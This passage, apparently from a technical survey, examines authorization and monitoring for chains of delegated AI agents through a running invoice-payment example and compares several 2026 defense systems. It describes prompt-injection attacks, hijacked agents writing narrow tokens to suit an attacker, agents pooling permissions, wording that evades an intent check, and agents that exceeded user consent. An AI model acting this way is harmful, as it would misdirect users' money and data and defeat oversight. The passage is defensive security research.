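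If Supplier B disputes Alice's €650 payment, the log should answer these questions:

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Who authorized the payment? | Alice, with the identifier of her consent record |
| Which agent made it? | The payment agent and its public key, and the assistant that delegated to it |
| Under which limits? | Every token in the chain, as the bank received it |
| From which instruction? | Alice's original sentence and the permissions she approved |
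| What happened? | The payee, amount, time and result, and which copy of the status list the bank checked |

The log needs to include the tokens themselves, because a link to Alice's current settings might show limits she changed after the payment. The copy of the status list shows whether the bank could have known about a cancellation when it paid. The log should also include refused requests and cancellations, since they may reveal an attack that failed.

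No single company is likely to have all of this. The bank has the tokens and the payment, and the assistant's vendor has Alice's sentence. A shared identifier can connect their records. In Sweeney's design, every token contains the identifier of the user's consent record, and signed receipts link the hand-overs in between.

Agents also need separate keys so that someone reading the log can tell them apart. Niyikiza recommends different keys for agents that plan the work and agents that call the tools. If the assistant and the payment agent shared a key, no one could tell from the signature which of them made the payment.

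### Authority is not an explanation

A signed chain can prove that the payment agent had permission to pay Supplier B €650 and that its key signed the request, but not why the agent made the request. The tokens and signatures look the same whether the agent read the invoice correctly, misread a different one or followed instructions in hidden text.

Niyikiza warns that a compromised agent in the middle of a chain can narrow a token in a way that serves the attacker. For example, Alice owes Supplier B only €650, but a hijacked assistant could write a child token that allows a single payment of exactly €1,900 to Supplier B. This token is much narrower than Alice's grant and passes every check.

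An investigator would need other evidence, such as the invoice the agent read, the text its model received, the model's output and the results of earlier tool calls. A reason the agent wrote down at the time can provide a lead, but not proof. The model's name in the log is also only a lead, because agents in Sweeney's protocol declare their own model.

### Who gets to see the chain

The details that help an investigator can also expose Alice's business to everyone who receives the chain, because Niyikiza's tokens are signed but not encrypted. Suppose Supplier C runs its own payment service and asks for the whole chain before it accepts €700. It would see the account numbers of Alice's two other suppliers and learn that she had authorized payments of up to €2,000. If her agents use the same keys everywhere, several services could also compare their records and work out which payments are hers.

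Niyikiza advises sending chains only to services that need to verify them. Alice's software could also request a separate root token for each supplier, so that none of them sees the others' details. This would mean more requests to the authorization server and more grants for Alice to track.

Sweeney recommends new keys for each session, which makes it harder for services to connect an agent's activities. New keys also make the agent harder to trace after an incident, unless someone keeps a private record of which keys belonged to it.

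With a central delegation server, outside services don't need to see the chain, but the server's operator sees every call Alice's agents make through it. Similarly, if an outside service has to ask the issuer about a particular token's status online, the issuer learns which token the service is checking. If the service instead downloads a list covering many tokens, the issuer can't tell from the download which one it is checking.

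Audit logs need protection as well. A thief can't use a stored token without its private key, but he can still read Alice's limits and see who her suppliers are. An organization can reduce this exposure by giving most staff only a hash of each chain and restricting access to the full copy. In a dispute, an investigator can retrieve the full copy and use the hash to check that nobody has altered it.

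## Limiting totals and combinations of actions

Suppose the assistant starts three payment agents on Friday, one for each invoice, and gives each a child token for payments of up to €2,000 to Alice's suppliers. No token grants more than the root token does, so every hop satisfies the attenuation rule. But if each agent makes one €2,000 payment, Alice's account loses €6,000. The limit also applies to each call separately, so even one agent could exceed her €2,000 total by paying twice.

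The subsumption test can't prevent this because it compares a child token with its parent but not with its siblings. Asor's draft limits the length of a chain but leaves the number of children to whoever runs the issuing system. Prakash's tokens have a budget field that caps each token separately, so the software that runs the agents has to add up what they spend. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that two agents can hold the same narrow permission when only one of them may use the remaining budget. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which agents exceeded their budgets.

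### Reserving the money in advance

One repair is to replace the three broad tokens with single-use tokens for exact amounts:

| Token | Payee | Amount | Left of €2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier A | €400 | €1,600 |
| 2 | Supplier B | €650 | €950 |
| 3 | Supplier C | €700 | €250 |

Together the tokens allow €1,750, however often the agents try to use them. The bank records each token's identifier when it accepts a payment and refuses that token afterwards. Checking one token doesn't require information about the other two, so three separate payment services could each handle one without communicating with each other.

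The assistant is the weak point because it writes the tokens. An attacker who controls it can write four more single-use tokens for €700, each within the root token's limits, and still has the root token. A component that the assistant can't influence therefore has to subtract each reservation before a child token becomes usable. *AESP* (2026) describes a payment protocol for agents that works this way. The protocol accepts a sub-agent only if its limits fit within the parent's remaining budget, and it also debits the parent for every payment the sub-agent makes. The user has to sign a certificate for each sub-agent, so Alice would sign three times on Friday.

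Reservations can also block legitimate payments. If Supplier C corrects its invoice to €760, the third token no longer covers it, even though Alice has €250 unreserved. Somebody has to cancel that token and issue another.

### A counter at the bank

The other fix is for the bank to keep a running total of everything agents spend under the root token. Every chain leads back to that token, so the bank can find the right total whichever agent is paying.

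| Request | Total before | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| €400 to Supplier A | €0 | Pay | €400 |
| €650 to Supplier B | €400 | Pay | €1,050 |
| €700 to Supplier C | €1,050 | Pay | €1,750 |
| €300 to Supplier B | €1,750 | Refuse, because the total would be €2,050 | €1,750 |

With this counter, ten payment agents together can spend no more than one agent could alone. *FactGate* (2026) applies the same idea to data. All the descendants of a grant share one ledger of the facts they have obtained, so creating more workers doesn't let them obtain more facts in total.

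A shared counter limits the total but doesn't reserve a share for each agent. In a test in *Token Budgets*, four sub-agents shared a cap of $0.05 and spent $0.04 in all. The pool served them in order of arrival, so one made 11 calls and another made 2. Similarly, an agent that overpays Supplier A could use up the money meant for Supplier C.

The bank also has to check and update the counter in one step. If two of its servers read €1,050 at the same moment and each approves a €700 payment, the total reaches €2,450.

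A service can't check a total offline because its records don't show what other services have spent since it lost contact with them. Suppose Alice has €700 left, and two payment services that can't reach each other each receive a request for €700. If both have to approve such requests from their own records, they may spend the money twice. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol avoids this for money that nobody has allocated in advance. Alice could allocate €350 to each service, and both could then keep working, but neither could pay a €700 invoice.

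Unlike the locally narrowed tokens described earlier, a shared total requires a live record that every service spending from it can reach. This adds little work in Alice's case because one bank makes all the payments.

### Payments with an unknown outcome

Suppose the connection drops after the payment agent requests €700 for Supplier C. If Alice's own software keeps the budget, it might treat the payment as failed after a minute and make the €700 available again. Another agent could then spend it before the original payment goes through, so the same €700 would be spent twice.

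Zhu and Wang's protocol continues to charge the budget until there is authenticated evidence that the payment succeeded or never can. A timeout doesn't count. With the first two invoices paid and the third uncertain, Alice's ledger would be:

€250 available + €700 uncertain + €1,050 paid = €2,000

Each payment also has a fixed identifier, so a repeated request returns the earlier result instead of paying again. But if no evidence ever arrives, Alice can't use the €700 under this grant, even if the bank never sent it. Zhu and Wang checked the design with formal models and simulated crashes, not in a live payment system. Their guarantee holds only if every payment passes through a gateway that follows the protocol.

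### Combinations of permitted actions

A total limits repeated use of one permission, but two permissions can also be harmful in combination. Suppose the assistant may read Alice's contracts, so that it can check prices, and may email her suppliers. An invoice contains hidden instructions to send Supplier A's contract to Supplier B. Reading the contract and emailing Supplier B are each permitted, so checking each request separately would allow both.

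A check with memory can apply a rule such as "no email to outsiders in a session that has read a contract":

| Request | Checked alone | Checked against earlier actions |
|---|---|---|
| Read Supplier A's contract | Allowed | Allowed and recorded |
| Email Supplier B | Allowed | Refused |

The rule would also stop the assistant from asking Supplier B for a missing account number, because it depends on the type of action and not the text of the email.

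In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a live agent exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs by combining steps that were each permitted. A guard that checked only whether each step suited the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that considered the combination stopped all of these failures.

### How Bounded Agents remembers a session

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents*, introduced earlier for its intersection rule, also specifies a memory for each session. A gateway between the agents and their tools records which types of action the agents have taken, in what order, and how much of several budgets they have used. The language model can't edit this record. Before each action, the gateway applies six checks:

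1. The agent has a verified identity in the chain.
2. The action is within the agent's scope and budgets and doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
3. The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy.
4. A high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly those arguments.
5. The audit store is available to record the action.
6. The action fits the task declared at the start, a comparison that the next section examines.

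If any check fails, the gateway refuses the action.

A forbidden pair rules out combining two types of action, in either order. Longer rules forbid a sequence of actions in a particular order, such as reading a document, copying it to another file and sending that file to a colleague. An attacker might use those steps to get around a rule against reading a document and then emailing outsiders.

Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome if every such outcome requires at least one listed pair of actions. When an agent requests the second action in a pair, the first is already in the record. The proof assumes that the gateway handles requests one at a time. Otherwise, it might check one agent's request to read and another's request to email before recording either action. The proof also assumes that the list of pairs is complete. When Muruaga removed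 one pair in a test, the success rate of data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

A new sub-agent inherits the count of how much budget its parent has already used, so delegation doesn't reset it. But the proof about budgets compares each agent only with its parent, so three sub-agents of the same parent could each use the same remaining budget unless the gateway updates one total for all of them. The budgets limit things like computation and the number of irreversible actions, not the amount of money spent. A limit of three irreversible actions would therefore stop a fourth payment but allow three payments of €2,000 each.

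Muruaga, the paper's only author, ran the evaluation on three public benchmarks. In AgentDojo, agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while reading hidden attacks. InjecAgent is a collection of 1,054 prepared attacks, and Agent Security Bench supplies 400 attack tools. For the AgentDojo attacks, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call, to simulate a model that the attacker fully controls.

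| Attack | Success without the checks | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, sending out data or money | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive attacks (200 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy attacks (200 cases) | 100% | 30% |
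| InjecAgent, stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |

A rule about combinations can't stop many of the attacks in the last row, because they need only one action, which the agent has permission to take. The stealthy attacks that succeeded used two data-exporting tools that the test setup had classified as writing data rather than sending it out.

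The checks also blocked useful work. Across 949 pairings of a task with an attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. In banking, the domain closest to Alice's task, completion fell from 68.8% to 58.8% with approvals and to 50.0% without them. The checks added negligible delay, with 99% taking no more than 0.24 milliseconds on an idle laptop, though this excludes time for network travel and writing to the audit store.

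### How AgentCap limits each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) tracks permissions as well as actions. To pay Supplier B, the assistant declares a purpose such as "pay_bill" and requests a token from a policy engine. In the paper's sample banking policy, the token is valid for one call within 30 seconds, and the assistant must already have permission to look up the balance. A separate gateway checks the token, the agent's identity and the number of calls left before it forwards the payment.

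The policy engine refuses a token that would form a forbidden combination with those already held in the session. The paper describes these combinations as permissions held at the same time. If the engine ignored expired tokens, an agent could read a contract, wait 30 seconds for that token to expire and then ask for permission to email the contract. The engine would therefore need to keep a record of expired tokens too.

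AgentCap also records where the values in a request came from. It refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text, such as an invoice, and not in Alice's instruction or another trusted source. This would stop the €250 "handling fee" to a stranger, but not an extra €250 to Supplier B, because the sample policy checks the source of the recipient and not of the amount.

Each agent has a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after a refusal or another suspicious event. After three such events, the system isolates the agent. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments, so one refused request would block the assistant from paying. The assistant would then have to complete 79 normal actions to get back to 0.8. An honest mistake, such as requesting a payment before looking up the balance, could delay Alice's invoices for a long time.

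AgentCap resembles the single-use repair, but its budget is a number of calls, and its policy language has no field for a total in euros. When an agent delegates a token, the child token's budget can't exceed the parent's. As with the three tokens at the start of this section, that rule alone doesn't limit what several child tokens can be used for together. Alice would still need the bank's counter to enforce her €2,000 ceiling.

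The two authors, both at Virginia Tech, ran their own evaluation, with one run per condition. They let the models decide whether to follow the attacks, so the attack success rates without protection are lower than Muruaga's.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
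| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

When there was no attack, the models' task completion rates were 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points lower with AgentCap. The median time for each operation was less than 0.2 milliseconds.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand from the benchmark's tools and user tasks, then froze them before the tests. A company whose users ask for unexpected things wouldn't have that advantage. This advantage also affects their comparison with Progent, the rule-based system described in the second section. Progent completed 59.64% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with GPT-4o, but a language model wrote its policies during the run. When Muruaga gave Progent handwritten policies, it completed about as many tasks as his own system,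 and no attacks succeeded on either. The quality of the policies may explain much of the gap between Progent and AgentCap.

### Leaks that appear only between runs

Even a check that uses a session's full history cannot detect some leaks. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, an assistant is allowed to tell people when its user is free but not why she is busy. Suppose her free times are the same in two runs, but the assistant offers Tuesday when a busy hour is a confidential interview and Thursday when that hour is an ordinary meeting. Each offer is acceptable by itself, but the difference between them reveals something about the interview.

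Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any leak of this kind. When nine language models judged the actions separately, they approved nearly all of them, but they flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. A monitor could instead block every reply after the assistant reads a private calendar entry, but that would stop legitimate replies too.

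Comparing runs isn't conclusive either, because a language model may choose different days by chance. A tester has to repeat both cases many times and even then gets only statistical evidence. None of the six guard systems that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

### Agents that pool their permissions

Dividing permissions between agents doesn't always prevent the permissions from being combined. Suppose the invoice-reading agent can open contracts but can't send email, and a correspondence agent can send email but can't open contracts. The first can copy a contract into a message to the second, which then emails it to a stranger. A history of the whole session would show both the opening of the contract and the email, while each agent's own history would show only one of them.

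*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives a formal test for such cases. One form of the test requires two distinct agents, a way for one to influence the other, and permissions that combine into something forbidden. To apply it, Alice's software would need a list of what each agent may do, a map of the messages and shared files that connect them, and a list of forbidden combinations. A match shows that the agents could pool their permissions, even if they haven't done so.

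Pieces of information from different agents may not look sensitive until someone combines them. In an example from *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), one agent contributes "12", another contributes "34", and a third joins them into the access code 1234. The paper's check runs when an agent tries to send the complete code, and it requires a permission that covers the code, the recipient and the agent sending it. This avoids having to assess every earlier message, but the check must still recognize the code, which could be difficult if the third agent spelled it out in words.

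*AuthorityLens* (2026) measures how many parties must act together to bring about an outcome. If the assistant can both read and email a contract, the number is one. Dividing these permissions between a reading agent and a correspondence agent raises it to two. But if the correspondence agent does whatever the reading agent asks, an attacker needs to mislead only the reading agent, so the division protects Alice less than it seems to.

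Pooling is hardest to detect when the two steps happen in different sessions or at different companies. In Muruaga's own tests, 23 of 24 attack variants failed. The successful one read a document in one session and sent it in another. If separate companies run the document store and the email service, neither sees both steps unless they combine their records.

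## Checking actions against the purpose of the task

Suppose the bank enforces every limit described so far. Alice's agents can pay only her three suppliers, no more than €2,000 in total, and only until Friday at 17:00. On Wednesday, her bookkeeper enters a fourth invoice, for a €200 deposit to Supplier A on next year's order, and marks it approved. The invoice is due this week and brings the total to €1,950, so the payment is within every limit. But Alice was thinking of three invoices when she gave her instruction, and she might not want to pay a deposit she hasn't seen.

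Records can answer some of the remaining questions, but others depend on what she meant:

| Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the accounting system list this invoice as approved? | Look it up |
| Has somebody already paid it? | Look it up |
| Is this the version Alice approved? | Compare hashes, if the system stored one when she approved it |
| Did she mean to include the bookkeeper's deposit? | Judge what she meant, or ask her |
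| Would she still pay Supplier B if half the goods were missing? | Judge what she would want, or ask her |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classifies tasks partly by how easily someone can verify the result and how much success depends on preference. A bank can easily confirm that an invoice was paid, but not that Alice wanted to pay it.

Checking an action against a record is useful only if the agent can't change the record. If the agent can mark invoices as approved, an attacker who controls it can approve an invoice and then pay it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns of a similar problem with access rules that depend on facts such as a request's purpose. If no reliable source supplies those facts, the rules either block too many requests or rely on information from the model they are supposed to control.

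Checking an agent's action against a request sometimes takes both a lookup and judgment. In an example from the same survey, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, with a limit of $1,500. The agent finds one for $847, but the limit would also allow one for $1,400. Software could repeat the search to check the price, but someone would still have to judge whether "cheapest" includes a journey with three changes and a night in an airport.

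### How purpose gets lost between agents

Each agent rewrites the task for the next one, and the reasons for a payment can disappear along the way:

| Hop | Instruction | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Alice to the assistant | "Pay the approved supplier invoices due this week, up to €2,000 in all" | |
| Assistant to the payment agent | "Pay the open invoices from Suppliers A, B and C" | The approval, the due date and the total |
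| Payment agent to a helper | "Send €650 to Supplier B" | The invoice |
| Helper to the bank | A payment request with an account number and an amount | Any reason for paying |

If Alice withdraws her approval of Supplier B's invoice on Thursday, the helper could still pay it, because its instructions don't require it to check whether her approval still stands. Its token would still be valid, and the bank could trace the token back to her. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls such an action "authenticated but semantically detached" from the original authorization. The paper argues that a secure chain needs both cryptographic continuity, which shows who called whom, and semantic continuity, which preserves the task, its purpose and any restrictions on data.

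The survey assesses three ways of building agent systems: a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and an illustrative chain between two organizations. It finds that all three share a weakness, because their components pass each other a credential but not a task. Bedrock does better on enforcement than the chain between two organizations because every call goes through Amazon's permission system. But when one Bedrock agent calls another, the second uses the permissions of a role rather than a narrower subset of what the user delegated. These ratings are based on documentation and protocol capabilities, not tests of running systems.

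For Tomašev and colleagues, delegation transfers responsibility and accountability as well as authority, and the parties need to be clear about what the delegator intends. In the chain above, the helper receives authority to pay but not the information it needs to judge whether the payment is right. It could reasonably be responsible for using the correct account number, but not for checking an approval that isn't mentioned in its instructions.

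Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from research on human organizations, meaning the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. Current models have a wide zone, because they generally comply unless a request clearly violates their safety training or system instructions. In a long chain, one agent's misunderstanding can therefore pass through all the others. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous and then challenge it or ask a person. The payment agent might ask which of the open invoices Alice had approved. But they note that models tend to go along with requests, which makes such questions less likely.

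Whether responsibility passes to an AI agent at all is also disputed. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) contrasts a view it attributes to Chan and colleagues, that the principal is responsible for what the agent does, with traditional forms of delegation. In those, responsibility for carrying out the task passes to the delegate, who normally has to accept it in some way. A payment agent can acknowledge a message but can't repay Alice's €650, so assigning it responsibility would help her only if a person or company were answerable for it.

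### How SentinelAgent checks intent

The last of the six checks in Muruaga's gateway, described in the previous section, compares an action with the task declared at the start. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, makes a similar comparison each time one agent delegates to another. The system is a prototype intended for US federal agencies, and a central Delegation Authority Service issues all its tokens. With invented field names, the payment agent's token might look like this:

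```
{
  "id": "delegation-2",
  "source": "assistant",
  "destination": "payment-agent",
  "scope": ["make_payment"],
  "intent_text": "Pay Supplier B's invoice for EUR 650",
  "intent_vector": "(a list of numbers representing the text)",
  "policies": ["(security controls that must apply)"],
  "permitted_calls": ["POST /payments"],
  "parent_hash": "(hash of the assistant's token)",
  "exp": 1791543600,
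  "signature": "(the authority service's signature)"
}
```

The first token in the chain contains Alice's request, and the service compares every later description with that request. This prevents the descriptions from drifting gradually, each resembling the previous one, until the last has little to do with what she asked for.

When the assistant asks to delegate, the service confirms that the payment agent is registered, that the new scope is no wider than the old one, that the required policies still apply, and that the assistant's token hasn't expired. It then checks the intent in three steps:

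1. It refuses the request if the description contains a word or phrase from a list of warning signs, such as "exfiltrate" or "by race".
2. A small language model judges whether the description contradicts the original goal. The software presents the goal as what the agent is authorized to do and the description as what it is doing now. The model can answer that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Only a contradiction counts against the request.
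3. If the model finds a contradiction, the service overrules it when the description contains an ordinary work term, such as "verify" or "calculate", and no warning sign.

The third step exists because the model often misclassifies a change of topic as a contradiction. But it also makes the check easy for an attacker to evade. A compromised assistant could describe a theft as "verify the supplier's balance and settle it", and the word "verify" would override the model's finding of a contradiction.

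The assistant also writes the description that the service judges. That description could be "Pay Supplier B's invoice for €650" whether the invoice is genuine, already paid or no longer approved.

Intent is one of seven properties that the system is meant to preserve:

| Property | What the service checks | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing authority | The new scope lies within the old one | Set comparison |
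| Preserving intent | The description doesn't contradict the original goal | Word lists and a language model |
| Preserving policies | All the original security controls still apply | Set comparison |
| Reconstructing the history | Each token contains a hash of the one before it | Hash lookup |
| Containing violations | High-risk calls need fresh authorization, and agents making medium-risk calls check for revocation at intervals | Fixed rules |
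| Matching calls to the scope | The address and type of each call are on the permitted list | List lookup |
| Matching outputs to the scope | The label on each result is on the permitted list | List lookup |

Patil calls intent the only probabilistic property and the other six deterministic. A program explored about 2.7 million states of a formal model of the design and found no violation of those six. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but they hold in practice only if the service implements them correctly.

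Deterministic checks can also allow actions that don't serve the task's purpose. In SentinelAgent, the list of permitted calls specifies addresses and request types, not payees or amounts, so permitting "POST /payments" would let an agent pay €650 to anyone. The output check reads a label such as "summary", not the summary itself.

### What the tests found

Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios, of which 150 were attacks and 366 were harmless requests.

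| Checks in use | Attacks caught | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, with an off-the-shelf model | 13.3% | 0% |
| Permitted calls | 86.7% | 0% |
| Permitted outputs | 13.3% | 0% |
| Permitted calls and outputs | 100% | 0% |
| All three | 100% | 0% |

The two list checks caught every attack on their own, so the intent check didn't raise the detection rate. It did catch 20 attacks earlier, before the service issued a token. The benchmark contains exactly 20 attacks with telltale keywords, so the word list probably accounts for most of these early detections. On government delegation texts, the off-the-shelf language model detected only 1.7% of malicious descriptions.

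Training the model on 190 examples of government delegations raised this to 88.3%, but it then also rejected 12.3% of harmless descriptions. The override in the third step brought the system's false alarms back to zero. The 88.3% comes from cross-validation, in which a model trains on part of a small dataset and is tested on the rest. Patil lists it alongside the results for the 150 attacks, but it can't be the share of those attacks caught, because 88.3% of 150 is 132.45, which isn't a whole number. It is therefore unclear how many of the 150 the trained model would catch.

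In a separate test, 20 of 23 carefully reworded attacks got past the intent check. The list checks stopped them, but only because they also involved a forbidden call or output. Patil acknowledges that an attack with an innocent description, a permitted call and a permitted output would succeed. An extra €250 for Supplier B would be such an attack.

The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Patil designed both the defense and the benchmark and chose categories of attack that at least one of the checks could catch. Further tests used other methods, such as altered web addresses, and the system blocked all 45 attacks in one of these tests. But those attacks mostly test the lists and provide little evidence of whether software can recognize intent.

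Patil argues, by analogy with Rice's theorem, that no deterministic program could classify every such description correctly. Under that theorem, no general procedure can decide nontrivial questions about what programs do. Patil concedes that this isn't a formal proof, because a description in English isn't a program. The examples are more persuasive. "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could mean helping community groups or selling data to insurers, and even a better model would need other information to tell which was meant.

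### Delegation as a contract that software can check

*Overlaying Governance* takes a different approach and uses no language model to make its decisions. It treats delegation as a contract-like relation between the party that assigns a duty and the party that performs it. A server stores these relations in a graph and evaluates them whenever an agent wants access. For Alice's invoice-reading agent, the graph might include:

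```
alice             delegates to    assistant (until Friday 17:00)
assistant         delegates to    invoice-reader
session-12        is held by      invoice-reader
session-12        is active in    supplier-invoices
october-folder    belongs to      supplier-invoices
alice             may view        october-folder
```

The rule for viewing the folder is

may view = permitted people ∪ (agents active in the folder's scope ∩ agents delegated by a permitted person)

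The invoice reader satisfies both conditions in the brackets. If Alice deletes the first relation, the next check fails unless another permitted person has also delegated to the agent.

The framework has six types of delegation: full, limited in scope, conditional, limited in depth, limited in time, and dependent on approval by several people. Its formal proof shows that an agent gains access only if some person has the relevant permission, a valid chain leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the right scope.

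These conditions don't require the session to belong to that person's task. Suppose Alice and her business partner both delegate to the same assistant, and only the partner may see the payroll folder. If the folder is in the same scope as the invoices, the assistant could open it while working for Alice. The framework describes a session as acting under a specific delegation, but its published rules record only which agent holds the session. A developer would need to link each session to its delegation.

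Under the requirements in *Overlaying Governance*, a delegation should define its purposes, but no relation in the model represents purpose. Alice's software could add some relevant facts, such as a relation between an invoice and the person who approved it. The server would then refuse to authorize a payment after Alice withdrew her approval. This would make her approval an enforceable condition instead of something to look up, but the graph still couldn't show whether she meant to include the deposit.

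| | SentinelAgent | *Overlaying Governance* |
|---|---|---|
| Where the purpose appears | In the text of each token | Nowhere, although scopes and conditions can reflect part of it |
| What decides whether an action fits | Lists, fixed rules and a language model | A query of the graph |
| Main way it can fail | The model misjudges a description, or the description is false | The relations omit something that matters |

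*Overlaying Governance* tested performance on synthetic document-sharing and messaging systems with up to about 786,000 relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, although in the largest case the average check took about 2.2 times as long as it did without the agent rules. The tests measured speed and memory, so they provide no evidence about attacks or misunderstood tasks.

### Should a credential carry the user's intent?

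Including Alice's words is useful because the party best placed to stop a payment usually knows the least about its purpose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the trade-off. A check close to the model has access to the task, but an attacker may be able to bypass it. Bypassing a check at the bank is much harder, but the bank may see only a valid token and a payment request. If the token contained Alice's sentence, the bank could at least notice that she had asked for approved invoices and request evidence of approval. She could also use the sentence later to dispute a payment.

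But including the sentence doesn't make its meaning clear. Suppose Alice approves a €650 invoice from Supplier B, which then cancels it and issues a replacement for the same amount with a different order number. If she has signed the words "approved supplier invoices", the signature proves that someone with her key accepted those words, but it's unclear whether they cover the replacement. The survey distinguishes proof that someone used a key from proof that a person understood and intended a particular result. More cryptography can't provide the second kind of proof. The survey suggests asking a person about consequential actions, or using formal methods to show that an action necessarily falls within the original instruction.

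A language model could judge whether the replacement counts, but it would have to rely on documents the supplier wrote. A dishonest supplier could add a line claiming that Alice had agreed to the change. A model's approval should therefore never permit an action outside the fixed limits. It is safer to let the model only refuse an action or refer it to Alice, because a mistake then causes a delay or an unnecessary question.

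A system can stop some attacks without interpreting their meaning. In another example from the survey, a user asks an assistant to summarize her meetings, and an invitation contains a request to email her salary details to an outside address. The system refuses to look up the salary or send the email because the user had given it permission only to read her calendar and the request came from untrusted text.

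This approach is harder to apply to invoices. The amount and account number normally come from a document the supplier wrote, so a rule against using untrusted text would block every payment. Alice's accounting system could solve most of this problem by recording the invoice number, amount, account and a hash of the document when she approves an invoice. Her software would then compare each payment with that record and reject an extra €250 for Supplier B, even if the agent described it convincingly.

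The replacement invoice would fail too, since it has no approval record. Software should then ask Alice about the specific change. The survey recommends showing the action, its details and the sources that led to it. She might see "Supplier B has replaced the invoice you approved. The amount is the same, but the order number is different", with both documents attached. If she accepts the new invoice, the accounting system can record her decision, and the payment agent can go ahead without guessing what she meant.

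## What authorization leaves to the agent

Suppose Supplier B sends a fourth invoice, for €250, for a delivery that never took place. The words "Approved, order 118" appear at the top. Alice's software doesn't keep the approval records described in the previous section, so the invoice-reading agent believes the document and reports four approved invoices. On Friday morning, the assistant derives a token that lets the payment agent pay Supplier B exactly €250. The bank then checks the request:

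| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the right key sign each token in the chain? | Yes |
| Does the last token stay within the root token? | Yes, it allows one payee instead of three and €250 instead of €2,000 |
| Is it before Friday at 17:00? | Yes |
| Does the payment agent hold the key named in its token? | Yes |
| Does the week's total stay within Alice's ceiling? | Yes, €1,750 + €250 = €2,000 |

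The bank pays the invoice, and nobody stole a key, the invoice contained no hidden instruction, and every agent stayed within the authority it was given. The payment would probably pass an intent check too, because Alice's request was to "pay Supplier B's approved invoice." Checking the invoice against a record of approvals would have stopped the payment, unless the supplier had also fooled the bookkeeper who enters the approvals.

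### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of a program misusing authority it legitimately held. The program was a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can run.

The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also saved debugging output to whatever file the user named, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

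According to Hardy, the basic problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the system, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. Checking for the name of the billing file wouldn't have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files. Blocking the whole directory would have stopped people who had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

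Hardy's solution was a capability, which identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file. Someone without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, so they couldn't trick the compiler into writing to it.

Attenuated tokens apply this idea to agents. If a payment agent has to present a token that comes from Bob and names his account, Bob can't trick it into paying his invoice from Alice's account.

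Niyikiza claims that the draft protects against this form of the problem, but notes that an attacker can still steer an agent to the wrong resource among those its token covers. If the payment agent's token lists all three suppliers, a hidden instruction could make it send Supplier A the €700 that Alice owes Supplier C. The draft therefore recommends making the last token as narrow as the task allows.

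That advice doesn't help with the false invoice. The assistant did write a very narrow token, but it took the token's payee and amount from the dishonest supplier's document.

### What the attenuation draft leaves open

Niyikiza's draft lists several threats that its tokens don't address. The tokens limit the tools an agent may call and the values it may use, but not which permitted calls it makes, in what order, or how many times.

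| Left to the agent | What it could do with valid tokens |
|---|---|
| Which actions to take | Pay the false invoice and leave Supplier C unpaid |
| The order | Pay Supplier B first and look up Alice's approval afterwards |
| How often | Pay Supplier A's €400 invoice twice |

The draft suggests rate limits, audit logs and monitoring of the agent's behavior as additional controls. The single-use tokens and running totals described earlier would also limit repeated payments.

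The bank also has to trust the judgment of every agent that narrowed the authority along the way. A hijacked assistant can narrow a token to suit an attacker (see the section on revocation). The draft warns that a merely misdirected agent can do the same, such as the honest assistant that believed the false invoice. A depth limit reduces the number of agents that can make this mistake, but a single mistaken agent can still produce a token that suits the attacker.

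### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

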